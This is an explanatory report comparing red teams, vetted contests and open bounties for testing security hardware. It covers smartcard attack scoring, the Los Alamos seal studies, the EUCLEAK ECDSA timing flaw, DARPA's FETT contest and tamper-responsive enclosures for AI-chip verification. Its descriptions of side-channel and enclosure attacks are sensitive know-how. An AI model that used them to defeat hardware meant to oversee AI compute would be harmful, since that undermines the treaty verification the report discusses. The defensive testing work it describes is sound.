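# Red teams, closed contests and open bounties for testing security hardware

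## What is tested, and how the three formats differ

Security hardware is any physical device that must keep a secret, enforce a rule or show tampering even while an attacker holds it. Examples include the chips on bank cards, SIM cards, the modules in which banks keep their master keys, and the seals that inspectors fix to nuclear material. A web server mainly has to resist attacks over a network, whereas the owner of a bank card can put it under a microscope. Makers and buyers therefore pay people to attack these devices before anyone hostile does. They can hire a red team, a named group that earns its fee whether or not it breaks the device. They can run a closed contest among attackers they have screened. Or they can post an open bounty, a reward for anyone who breaks the device under published rules.

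### What the hardware has to do

A security chip may store a cryptographic key, a long secret number that the chip uses to sign messages or unlock data. The chip's owner can request any number of signatures but should never be able to read the key. Anyone who reads it can forge the chip's signature on any message, and recipients cannot tell the forgeries from real signatures.

A tamper-evident enclosure around an AI server has to meet a lower standard. An intruder may get in, as long as an inspector who arrives months later can see that it happened. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two stronger grades. Tamper-resistant hardware makes tampering too costly for some of the relevant attackers, and tamper-proof hardware makes it too costly for all of them.

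Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and reacts to it, for example by erasing its keys. One design embeds a conductive mesh in the wall of the enclosure and continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. Drilling into the wall changes the reading and triggers the erasure. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also consider reactions that destroy the AI chip, such as a voltage surge or a coating of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to wreck the circuits. Cooling complicates these designs because Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must leave through the same wall that keeps probes out. Petrie and Aarne judged that a state could probably break the best enclosures of 2025. They found it hard to estimate how much each broken device would cost that state, and a test should supply that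 kind of figure.

### Which attacker

No device withstands everything, so a test needs a threat model, which states which attackers the device must withstand and what access, skill and equipment they have. The older paper *Tamper Resistance* shows why the threat model matters. A service engineer could disable the tamper protection of the Visa security module, a box that held banks' keys, on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks did not see this as a problem, because they kept the box in a watched computer room and controlled the engineer's visits closely. The maker of a pay-TV smartcard could not rely on such controls, because its opponents could buy many cards and work on them at home.

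Threat models today are often short profiles of the attacker. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, written for an open-source project on security chips that hold keys, covers attackers with physical or remote access, skills from layman to expert, and equipment from none to custom-built tools. The design is public, so only the signing keys count as secret knowledge.

OpenPRoT took these categories from smartcard certification, where laboratories use them to score attacks. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, awards points for the time an attack takes and the expertise, knowledge of the design, access to samples and equipment it requires. The laboratory scores each attack in two phases. "Identification" covers working out the attack and demonstrating it once, and "exploitation" covers repeating it on another unit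 from written instructions. For time, an attack that takes more than a month to find and less than a day to repeat gets 5 points for identification and 3 for exploitation. A higher total across all factors means a more demanding attack. If the first success yields a master key common to every unit, exploitation earns no points because no work remains.

Anyone who commissions a bounty or a red team is mostly paying for identification. Somebody who wants to cheat with ten thousand chips will worry at least as much about exploitation. Laboratories often estimate the exploitation part of the score without carrying out that part of the attack.

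### The main classes of physical attack

Fault injection disturbs a chip, for example through its power supply or with a laser, so that it makes a mistake the attacker can exploit, such as skipping a security check or giving up data it should withhold. In a side-channel attack, the attacker only has to measure information that the chip leaks through its power use, timing or emissions. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) explains that even when an algorithm is mathematically sound, the chip that runs it can draw power in a pattern that correlates with the key.

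In invasive analysis, attackers open the package and work on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, with the instruments that chip makers use to diagnose their own failures. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) lists ion-beam milling and optical probing among the techniques for extracting the contents of logic and memory. For fault attacks, *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) says that opening the package takes more money and time but gives attackers more precise control. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can image or alter a finished chip, keep getting cheaper, so a threat model from five years ago may leave out attackers who can now afford these tools.

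An attacker can leave the protected chip untouched and replace the parts around it. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-centre AI work. Makers can respond by pairing components, so that each part checks the identity of those around it and does not work with one it does not recognise. Enclosures have a cruder version of the same weakness, since an attacker who can make a convincing copy of a seal does not have to defeat the original.

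A server in a protective box exposes all of this at once. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) sorts attacks by scale, from the whole enclosure through the circuit board to the inside of a chip. Skills do not carry over well from one scale to another, so someone who is excellent at attacking chips with a laser may not be able to get past the enclosure's lid. An attack that calls for experts in unrelated fields, such as machining and microelectronics, scores 5 points for identification, while one that needs a single expert scores 2. Whoever recruits the testers also has to find people with these different skills.

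### Why testing hardware is harder than testing software

Testing hardware can destroy it, as when a tester etches too far into a chip or drills through an enclosure that then burns out its contents. Unlike a crashed program, a destroyed device can't be restarted and has to be replaced, and AI chips are expensive. Destructive tests also can't be run on every unit that will be used. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest extensive testing of about one finished device in a thousand. If someone has slipped *n* compromised devices into production, and each device has a probability *p* of selection, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one in a thousand, that chance is 63 percent for a thousand compromised devices but only about 1 percent for ten, and an attacker who wants to steal an AI model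 may need only one. Detection also depends on the testers recognising a compromised device when they examine it.

The equipment and labour required limit who can attack security hardware. A bug hunter can look for browser flaws with a laptop, and some fault injection is cheap enough for amateurs, but few individuals own an ion beam. ENISA allows about three person-months for testing a new smartcard chip, even for a laboratory that already owns its tools.

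Makers can fix flaws in firmware, the low-level code on a device, by sending out an update, so a published flaw is dangerous only until people install the update. A flaw in the silicon or in the mesh of an enclosure usually stays until somebody replaces the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a change would take one to four years to reach all the leading AI chip designs, and that the new generation would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old one in frontier AI development. A published flaw in an AI chip's enclosure could therefore be useful to attackers for roughly four to eight years.

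### Four choices that define the formats

The sponsor, who pays for the test, must decide who may enter, what payment depends on, what access and documents the attackers get, and who learns the result. Red teams, closed contests and open bounties are the usual combinations of these choices.

| | Dedicated red team | Closed vetted contest | Open bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may enter** | One group that the sponsor names | Attackers whom the organiser has screened | Anyone who accepts the published rules |
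| **What payment depends on** | Time spent | Usually a successful break before the deadline | A successful break |
| **Access and documents** | Often internal design files and special samples | Usually the same kit for every entrant, sometimes with confidential papers | Usually the product on sale and its public documents |
| **Who learns the result** | The sponsor, who may publish | The organiser and the maker, sometimes other entrants | The sponsor first, often the public later |

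The features that usually distinguish the three formats can easily be combined in other ways. A sponsor can publish a red team's whole report, or give the circuit diagrams to every bounty hunter who asks. A bounty is open if anyone can take part. For example, when Raspberry Pi offered a bounty for extracting the secrets in its RP2350 chip, anyone could buy the chip and try.

Testers' access to documents and samples deserves more attention than it usually gets. For devices in security boxes, ENISA sorts documents into public ones, restricted ones that the vendor releases on request and logs, and sensitive ones such as the internal design. It sorts samples into non-functional ones, which are good for studying the mechanics, working ones that may carry test keys, and fully operational units. A team with design files and non-functional samples can skip weeks of reverse engineering and will probably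 find more, but a sceptic may object that no real attacker would have had the files. Certification laboratories address that objection by adding points for the help. Bounties and contests rarely account for it, so their results are harder to compare.

Every format also needs a scope, meaning the attacks and targets that the rules allow and reward.

### Pwn2Own, a borderline case

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme through which the security company Trend Micro buys reports of unknown flaws. Its targets include phones, printers and smart-home devices as well as software. Under its public rules for the October 2026 event in Ireland, the contest is "open to all", and anyone can write in to register. However, entrants must have already earned at least $15,000 from the programme. The sponsor can exempt up to ten newcomers from this requirement. Registration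 closes at 80 entries. The sponsor may refuse entries that break the rules, and it alone decides what counts as success.

Close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours of registration for the Berlin event in May 2026, a surge that the organisers attributed to AI tools. They turned away researchers with working exploits for the first time in the contest's 19 years, according to *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (Security Point Break, 2026). One of the rejected researchers reported a Firefox flaw to Mozilla instead, and Mozilla's fix invalidated other contestants' Firefox entries. The organisers then announced the new earnings bar and cap in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026). The Irish event still drew more than 60 entries, and contestants won $1,262,000 for 98 previously unknown flaws, according to *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026).

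Pwn2Own has become a closed contest for vetted entrants, with a small opening for others. Its payment rules also fit a closed contest. The first contestant to break a target takes the full prize, and each contestant gets at most three attempts of ten minutes. Findings go to the affected vendors, while the winners' technical write-ups become the sponsor's property. But the rules exclude most of the attacks described above. Contestants may attack a phone through its radios, browser or USB port but may not take it apart, so those 98 flaws, though a substantial result, are almost no evidence of how any of the devices would withstand a laser or an ion beam.

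### Two aims, and hardware that needs both

A sponsor may run a test to find flaws or to convince others that the device is sound. These aims can conflict. Giving testers confidential design files helps them find more flaws, but outsiders who cannot see the files or choose the testers have less reason to believe the result. Publishing every finding reassures outsiders, but it also shows attackers how to exploit any flaws in the silicon.

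The makers of most products can concentrate on the first aim, but makers of hardware that checks how rivals use AI chips must pursue both. The most developed proposal for such hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports for the British research funder ARIA, introduced the idea. Each AI chip would sit in a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, between it and the outside world. The processor could sign a statement that, for example, training a certain model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing how the developer trained it. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the signing key. Two states that could not agree on a human inspector might then accept the device as a trusted third party.

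A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the states only want to verify what happened. If they want the chips to enforce a promise about the future, the enclosure must also disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules, because a state that has openly left the treaty no longer cares whether an inspector sees signs of tampering.

The attacker in this threat model is the chip's owner, possibly with a government behind it. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working on covert cheating, and thousands after an open breach. An undiscovered flaw could therefore be very valuable, so there is good reason to search hard for one. But the same government may have helped to design or build the device, and its rivals will suspect a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating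 random numbers. They expect such tricks to be harder to spot in physical defences, where the science is younger and formal proof of correctness is harder to obtain. Even a highly skilled American red team that found no flaws in an American enclosure would do little to reassure Beijing.

The reports call for testing in rather soft terms. The development plan in the second report, for an effort of $10 million to $100 million, calls for evidence that the tamper-evident enclosure is secure, "ideally with red-team testing", and for red-teaming of the guarantee processor "if possible". It estimates 2 to 10 person-years for adapting existing tamper-evidence methods and 10 to 40 for designing the processor, but gives no separate figure for attacking either. Petrie and colleagues hope for thorough red-teaming once governments begin to require the technology, and later for destructive reverse-engineering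 of samples to check that the chips match their design documents.

The third report adds a programme through which security researchers could obtain randomly selected devices and try new and known attacks on them. Random selection would stop a maker from handing over its best-built units. The proposal does not specify who would count as a security researcher, whether a successful attack would earn anything, or who would hear about it first. Depending on those choices, the programme could become a closed, vetted contest or an open bounty.

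## The case for dedicated red teams

A sponsor that hires a red team pays for hours of skilled work. Under a bounty or a contest, it pays only for success, so it can't know how many capable people will try, how long they will spend or which parts of the device they will examine. A contract can require two named people to spend six weeks on one alarm sensor, even if the work is dull. Raspberry Pi wanted some of this certainty for its RP2350 chip, so it hired the security firm Hextree to attack the chip in addition to running a public bounty.

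Some hardware would attract hardly any volunteer testers. In *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, Johnston and Warner (2010) doubted that breaking seals would become a popular hobby, as picking locks has. They thought it was too easy, and that a hobbyist would not know which inspection procedure the broken seal had to pass afterwards. Both worked on a team at Argonne National Laboratory whose job was to break seals.

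A named team can also sign a confidentiality agreement, so the maker can help it in ways that would be too risky with strangers. In smartcard certification, ENISA allows laboratories to ask for "open samples", which run any test program the tester chooses and may allow some of the firmware's defences to be switched off. The tester can scan such a chip for spots where a laser has an effect, without triggering a response that permanently disables the chip, and then attack the real product only at those spots. Laboratories can also get samples whose secret key they already know, so they can recover part of the key, check that it is correct, and estimate how long the rest would take.

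Testers also need enough ordinary samples. Johnston and Garcia report in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that clients often gave their team only one seal and wanted it back undamaged, though a good test takes dozens or even hundreds. Real attackers didn't face this limit, because most seal makers gave samples away. A sponsor that makes the device can supply as many samples as the testers need, and can hire a team that already has the instruments. The University of Cambridge's *TAMPER Laboratory*, which attacks security hardware, lists physics, chemistry, materials science and signal processing among the skills the work requires, and its members often have to build their own equipment.

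The sponsor can direct this effort at the whole threat model. ENISA describes nine families of attack that a smartcard laboratory must consider, from probing the silicon to biasing the random number generator, and the laboratory agrees with the certification body which ones to carry out. A bounty hunter who has found one way in has little reason to look for others. One who gives up after a month usually tells nobody, whereas a contract can require a record of every attempt, including failures. Johnston and Garcia wanted reports to state how many attacks the team devised, partly demonstrated, fully demonstrated and practised to perfection, along with the time, cost and any inside information each one required.

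A hired team can start testing before there is a product to sell. Johnston and Garcia complained that they received most seals only after production had begun, when it was usually too late to change the design. Changes to an AI chip's silicon take years to reach the field, so early testing could be worth more than anything found through a bounty after launch.

### The seal studies

Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne, shows what a standing red team can produce. Its sponsors included the US Department of Defense, private companies and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An inspector would notice a missing seal, so the team counted a seal as defeated only if the attacker opened it and resealed the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, and the normal inspection did not detect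 the tampering.

Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported that his team had defeated all 244 kinds of seal it studied, with 393 successful attacks. The seals ranged from simple mechanical ones to advanced electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. More than half were used for critical applications, and 19 percent had a role in nuclear safeguards.

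| Fastest attack on each of the 244 seals | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to carry out the attack** | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| **Cost of tools and supplies** | $78 | $5 |
| **Cost of attacking one more seal of the same design** | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| **Time to devise the attack** | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

These times are for one well-practised person using low-tech methods. The time to devise an attack does not include practice, which often took much longer.

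The Los Alamos team had plenty of advanced equipment but never needed it to defeat a seal. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Each extra dollar in price was associated with about 0.3 seconds of extra defeat time, and price accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation (a correlation of 0.10). When Johnston and Warner ranked the seals by level of technology, the correlation with defeat time was still only 0.19. Electronic seals gave attackers extra targets, such as the reader, its display and the power supply. Johnston thought much better seals were possible and blamed the poor results on how people designed and used the existing ones.

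A bounty would probably have produced less of this information, since it normally ends with the first success. The team found as many as eight separate attacks on a single design, then practised and timed them. It put the cost of attacking each further seal at nine cents, the kind of figure Petrie and Aarne could not supply for AI enclosures. The team also worked on defences and knew of simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60 percent of the attacks. These more often changed how people installed and inspected the seal than the seal itself.

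Inspectors were a large part of the problem. At a 2006 symposium, 71 tamper-detection experts were tested on tamper-evident packaging that a college student on the team had tampered with by low-tech means, and they did no better than random guessing. Even better inspectors would have missed some attacks. In an earlier count of 289 attacks on 198 designs, Johnston and Garcia classed about 15 percent separately because the team could not think of any technology that would detect them.

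The evidence for the 393 successes is weaker than the table suggests. Johnston's team had proved only 7 percent of them in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7 percent in informal tests. For 22 percent, users agreed that the attack would work after watching a demonstration, and for 30 percent they agreed after a briefing. For the remaining 34 percent, the team relied on its own judgement. So 86 percent of the attacks had not been tested on an inspector. The team had also designed nearly two dozen seals to replace conventional ones, so it had some interest in conventional seals doing badly. The packaging test makes the team's judgement easier to believe, but the figures are still partly expert opinion.

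Johnston and Garcia blamed the shortage of blind tests on sponsors, few of whom would pay for them. The same shortage would be serious for AI hardware. A tamper-evident enclosure, like a seal, depends on an inspector, who can miss an attack or report one that never happened. Under an AI treaty, a false alarm would amount to accusing a state of cheating, and Petrie and Aarne include a low false-alarm rate among their design goals. Inspectors in experiments know that tampering is likely, so they become unusually suspicious. A realistic test therefore needs ordinary inspectors doing their ordinary work, without warning. A sponsor can arrange that much more easily for a team under contract than for a crowd of bounty hunters.

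### How licensed laboratories score an attack

The laboratories that test smartcards are red teams with a shared scoring system. They work under Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying security products. The maker submits a chip, a licensed laboratory attacks it, and a certification body, usually a public agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Attack testing is graded by depth from 1 to 5, and the top grade is called AVA_VAN.5.

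The scoring tables come from the Joint Interpretation Library, or JIL, a set of documents shared by European certification bodies, and ENISA's draft is a version of them. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), from an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, uses the same method. The highest level of expertise requires experts in different fields, and the highest level of knowledge requires design material that only a handful of the maker's employees may see. The access score depends mainly on how many samples the attacker uses. The equipment score depends largely on price, with equipment up to €10,000 classed as "standard", up to €200,000 as "specialised" and anything above that as "bespoke".

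Hugues Thiebeauld, who ran the security company eShard, worked through an example in *Who tells you that your secure product is actually secure?* (2015). He used side-channel measurements to extract a complete key for AES, a standard cipher, from a secure element, the kind of chip found in bank cards.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
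| **Expertise** | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| **Knowledge of the design** | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| **Access to samples** | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| **Equipment** | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **17** | **9** |

The attack scores 26 on ENISA's scale, so the chip falls short of the 31 it needed. A score of 25 to 30 means that the device resists attackers of "moderate" potential, and it takes 31 or more to reach "high".

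Six of the 26 points were given because the attacker needed closely guarded design information. If somebody carried out the same attack in the same time using public documents, the total would drop to 20, which is two bands lower. The rating of every chip already sold therefore depends partly on whether the maker keeps its documents secret.

Open samples can add as many as nine points, depending on how tightly the maker controls them. The attack has to be scored twice, once as the laboratory carried it out and once as an attacker without the special samples would have to do it. The lower total normally counts.

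The method also gives credit for partial attacks. A laboratory that recovers part of a key can score the complete attack if it can show that the rest would follow, while a bounty hunter with half a key may well get nothing. The drawback is that people argue about the estimates. The maker can challenge the score, and the certification body decides if the parties can't agree. Thiebeauld also warned that a certificate covers only a defined list of assets and is valid only on the day of issue, because attacks improve afterwards.

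### Who chooses and pays the testers

The sponsor of a red team usually picks the team and may not want to hear bad news. Johnston and Garcia often found that the people assessing a security product were its makers, sellers or supporters, who rarely found much wrong with it. Other sponsors chose testers who were unqualified or lacked imagination, and who also found little. Some assessors worked inside the organisation they were testing and could damage their own careers by reporting serious problems. Many security managers thought an ideal assessment would find nothing, but Johnston and Garcia said such an assessment had "zero value".

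Certification makes the tester more independent of the maker, but not fully independent, because the maker normally selects and pays the laboratory and can take its next product elsewhere. This can affect results even when everyone is honest, since scoring an attack involves many small judgements, such as whether a step required an expert or only a proficient person. A laboratory that always takes the harsher view may lose customers.

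Makers also help write the scoring rules. Slides by CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, list chip and card vendors alongside laboratories and certification bodies in the group that sets the smartcard ratings. The vendors know things the others don't, including what second-hand laboratory equipment costs and who can get it, but they also benefit whenever the group gives an attack more points.

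### EUCLEAK

Even an honest laboratory can miss a flaw that nobody in its field thinks to look for. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French company that tests secure chips, revealed a side-channel flaw in the cryptographic library of Infineon, one of the biggest secure-chip makers. He estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and that the affected chips had passed about 80 evaluations at the two highest grades between 2010 and 2024. His breakdown by chip family adds up to 77 evaluations, plus 27 "maintenances", which extend an existing certificate to a changed product.

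The flaw affected ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. For each signature the chip picks a new secret number *k*. It combines *k* with the private key *d*, a digest *h* of the message and a public number *r* that it derives from *k*:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *N* is a public constant, and the signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and get the private key:

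*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

Infineon's library computed *k*⁻¹ with a version of Euclid's algorithm whose steps took slightly different times for different numbers. The library first multiplied *k* by a random number to disguise it, but the random number was too small to hide *k* properly. The timing showed up in the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug into a computer or phone to log in to their accounts. Once the device was opened, he needed a few minutes of measurements, about a day of computation and about €10,000 worth of equipment to clone the login key for an account. He still thought that people were safer with a vulnerable YubiKey than without one, because its main job is to stop phishing. A rough count on ENISA's tables gives the attack 22 points, 13 for more than a month of expert work with specialised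 equipment and 9 for repeating the attack within a day. The total would be a few points higher if the work counts as needing several kinds of expert, but the top grade requires 31.

The laboratories had the advantage of being able to see a library's source code during an evaluation, while Roche had to reconstruct the relevant part from measurements. To do so, he bought a cheap smartcard from another company, Feitian. It contained a similar Infineon chip and let him load keys of his own choosing, so it was effectively an open sample.

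The laboratories probably had no reason to be suspicious. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this version of Euclid's algorithm. He quotes a 2020 paper that describes it as safe, as far as was then known, and notes that LibreSSL, a widely used software library, had adopted it as a protection against side channels. Laboratories that share a catalogue of known attacks and read the same research tend to overlook the same things. Many of the 77 evaluations were also repeat certifications of the same chips and probably relied partly on earlier results, so there were far fewer than 77 independent searches.

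Similar cases came before EUCLEAK. Roche mentions two earlier attacks by independent researchers, ROCA and TPM-Fail, on products that had been through thorough evaluations. In 2021 NinjaLab itself published a flaw in older chips from NXP, another large manufacturer. These cases don't show what share of flaws the laboratories miss, because the flaws they catch before a chip goes on sale seldom become public.

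They also don't count against small specialist teams in general, since NinjaLab is one. Unlike the laboratories, it chose its own target and set its own deadline. Roche did the first stage of reverse engineering in early 2022, paused until spring 2023, got a negative result and closed the project that summer. He reopened it in early 2024 and had a working attack by March. A certification laboratory, with about three months, would have run out of time well before then, and few sponsors would have paid for a project that had already failed once.

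Later events support the case for confidential access. In July 2024 Infineon offered NinjaLab a chip with a corrected library. NinjaLab declined, because the correction would have been hard to check without the source code, and left the job to the licensed laboratory. Some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security then had to be recertified with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Red teams can also do follow-up work that earns no bounty. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group took on a request to reproduce the attack in late 2024, when any prize for finding it first would already have gone to someone else.

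### Making red teams more independent

Defenders of red teams can answer the conflict-of-interest objection by proposing that someone other than the maker choose the testers. A regulator or a large buyer could appoint the team, or draw it by lot from a list of qualified ones, and pay it from a fund to which all makers contribute. A laboratory could then fail a product without losing a customer. Certification already provides some independence, since public authorities license the laboratories and the certification body makes the final decision on scores. Independent appointment would remove some of the pressure to be lenient, but it probably wouldn't have exposed EUCLEAK any sooner, since nothing in Roche's account suggests that a laboratory saw the flaw and kept quiet.

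Rotating the teams is a better answer to shared blind spots. Johnston and Garcia accepted that the best attack on a device might turn up only later, when different people looked at it. But each new team needs time to learn the device, and more people see the confidential design. Rotation also loses experience. Johnston's team needed a median of 12 minutes to devise its fastest attack on a seal, but it had been studying seals for 15 years. A sponsor could keep one experienced laboratory and add a second team from another field each time, such as academic cryptographers who have never worked on smartcards. Telling the second team to ignore the catalogue of known attacks would help. Rotating only among licensed laboratories would do less, because they all work from that catalogue.

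The sponsor and the team can also agree on publication before the work starts, when neither knows whether the result will be embarrassing. Johnston and Garcia recommended a public summary without the sensitive details, so that outsiders could judge how thorough the assessment had been. They also wanted reports to give the assessors' qualifications and any conflicts of interest. The summary would be more useful if it also named the parts of the device that the team had not examined or had assumed to be safe. A note that nobody had measured the timing of Infineon's inversion step might have prompted a researcher to investigate it years earlier. It might equally have alerted an attacker, so the contract should also set how long the maker has to respond before publication.

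NinjaLab handled the timing this way without a contract. When it first wrote to Infineon, Yubico and the French and German authorities on 19 April 2024, it told them it expected the disclosure process to end in early September. It published on 3 September. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware in May. Keys bought before then kept the flaw, because a YubiKey's firmware can't be updated.

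## The case for closed vetted contests

A sponsor that rotates its red teams gets fresh ideas from only one team at a time, while a closed contest puts dozens or hundreds of people to work at once and pays mostly for results. Entrants with different jobs and training are also less likely to share a blind spot like the one that left Infineon's timing flaw unnoticed for 14 years.

Screening also limits the number of entrants, so the organiser can give each of them more help. Microsoft gave everyone in its 2020 contest a development kit, weekly office hours and direct access to its engineers, according to its article *Why we invite security researchers to hack Azure Sphere*. The contest had 70 entrants, and Microsoft could hardly have given the same help to all of the more than 3,500 people who applied. An organiser can also show screened entrants confidential documents under an agreement, as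 it can with a red team.

### DARPA's FETT contest

In 2017 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started a programme called SSITH to develop processors that protect flawed software. A common programming mistake lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory, and attackers use this to take control of computers. An SSITH processor should block the attack even if nobody has corrected the mistake. Four teams built designs, and the programme covered seven classes of weakness, including memory errors, code injection and information leaks.

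| Design | Team | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| **CHERI** | University of Cambridge and SRI International | Attaches limits to each memory address, so a program can reach only the memory it needs |
| **Morpheus** | University of Michigan | Encrypts code and the addresses that point to it, and changes the keys |
| **Sanctum** | MIT | Runs sensitive programs in enclaves, areas of memory closed to the rest of the system |
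| **HARD** | Lockheed Martin | Adds circuits that watch the main processor's instructions for signs of an attack |

In 2020 DARPA let outsiders attack these designs in a contest called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). DARPA called it a bug bounty but restricted entry to the existing pool of Synack, a company that sells security testing by freelance hackers it has vetted (DARPA, 2020). Anyone outside the pool could enter a two-week qualifying contest in June. DARPA (2020) reported at the launch that more than 500 people had registered and 24 had earned a shortcut into the pool, though they still had to pass legal checks.

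The entrants attacked each team's processor design as emulated on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, which they reached through Amazon's cloud. This avoided two usual problems with hardware testing, because nobody could destroy a sample and the design teams could correct a flaw without making a new chip. However, entrants could not point a laser at the processor or measure its power use. The rules in DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty* invited them to attack "the software layer". FETT therefore tested hardware defences against attacks through software, and produced almost no evidence about an attacker who holds the device.

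Each processor ran software with known flaws, such as a mock voter-registration system. Entrants could try to exploit those flaws, or write a flawed program of their own and show that the processor failed to protect it as promised. The design teams listed attack scenarios from easy to hard, and harder ones paid more. *Morpheus II*, a paper by the Michigan design's developers, Harris, Verma and colleagues, puts the top reward at $50,000 or more. Synack's limited engagements usually lasted two weeks, but DARPA allowed three months because processors take longer to understand.

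More than 580 people spent over 13,000 hours on more than 980 emulated processors and found ten valid flaws, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021). Seven were rated "critical" and three "high" on a standard severity scale. Most of the critical ones came from interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* describes how an entrant stole a password manager from an enclave by attacking the firmware that guarded it. Most reports came from entrants' own flawed programs, so a contest that allowed only attacks on the supplied software would have missed a lot.

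The design teams repaired four of the flaws during the contest (three, according to a separate DARPA summary), and entrants checked the repairs. DARPA expected the teams to deal with the rest either in the programme's final phase, when they were also due to produce real chips, or outside the funded work. The testing was much better timed than it usually was for Johnston's seal testers. DARPA (2021) later released the test platform as open source so that other developers could have their processors attacked in the same way.

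The hours average about 22 per entrant, or less than three working days, but some people put in far more. In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, an entrant who came in through the qualifying contest reports finding four flaws in Sanctum and two in CHERI over a few months. The entrant's earlier hardware experience included taking control of Blu-ray players at college. The Sanctum flaws were in the firmware that managed the enclaves, and the CHERI flaws were in the memory-management library and the operating system. The MIT and CHERI teams had published their source code, and the entrant started by reading it. Both teams responded quickly and in many cases sent back patches for checking.

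DARPA announced one total for all the designs and may have counted these findings differently. But if it counted them separately, one newcomer found six of the ten. A sponsor hiring a red team in early 2020 would have had little reason to pick this person. The contest needed hundreds of entrants partly because nobody could predict which ones would produce most of the findings.

### What Morpheus withstood

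None of the 535 people who attacked Morpheus broke it, although it was the second most attacked target. Other designs may also have gone unbroken, since Dark Reading's *Processor Morphs Its Architecture to Make Hacking Really Hard* called Morpheus "among the designs that repelled all attacks". The University Record's *U-M computer chip wins against 500+ hackers*, from Michigan's own news service, said that an "unhackable" chip had lived up to its name. But Todd Austin, one of the chip's designers, said "I think it is hackable" in IEEE Spectrum's *Morpheus Turns a CPU Into a Rubik's Cube to Defeat Hackers*, though he thought hacking it would be very hard.

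The target was a mock database of COVID-19 patients behind a web server. Entrants had to steal or change patient data by sending requests over the network. They knew which software was running and that it had flaws, and they had the tools to build their own Morpheus programs. They did not have the exact program file on the target, its encryption key or access to its debugging ports.

They also faced a simpler design than the publicity suggested. DARPA's launch announcement described a processor that reshuffled its code and data 20 times a second, as the original Morpheus did in simulation. Harris and colleagues entered Morpheus II, which changed its keys only when the system started or detected a fault. To make the chip easier to build, they had also dropped protection for data pointers, the stored addresses of a program's data. An attacker can tamper with these pointers to leak information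 or gain privileges without running foreign code.

The threat model left out fault injection, attacks that merely crash the system, and tampering with the start-up process or the random number generator. When the designers tried six classes of attack themselves, Morpheus II stopped four. The other two exploited passwords stored in a recoverable form and leaked information through an error message. Austin said the design also does not stop attacks such as SQL injection, in which a malicious request tricks a database into misusing its normal functions. The failed attempts in FETT are therefore evidence mainly about remote attackers who try to run their own code by corrupting a program's memory.

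Harris and colleagues estimated how long one such attack would take. The attacker guesses where a useful fragment of code is stored, and each wrong guess crashes the program. A guess takes 1.29 seconds and the restart 13.6 seconds. On the unprotected processor the attacker can search the possible locations one by one, which takes about 57,500 guesses, or almost ten days. Morpheus II picks a new key after every crash, so a failed guess doesn't narrow the search. With 2³² possible encrypted addresses, the expected time to find one fragment is:

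2³² × 14.89 seconds ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 2,000 years

The attack needs several fragments, but most of the delay comes from the slow restart of a 50 MHz prototype. With an instant restart, the same calculation gives about 175 years. The estimate also assumes the attacker can only guess. An attacker who found a way to leak encrypted addresses without causing a fault would not trigger a change of key.

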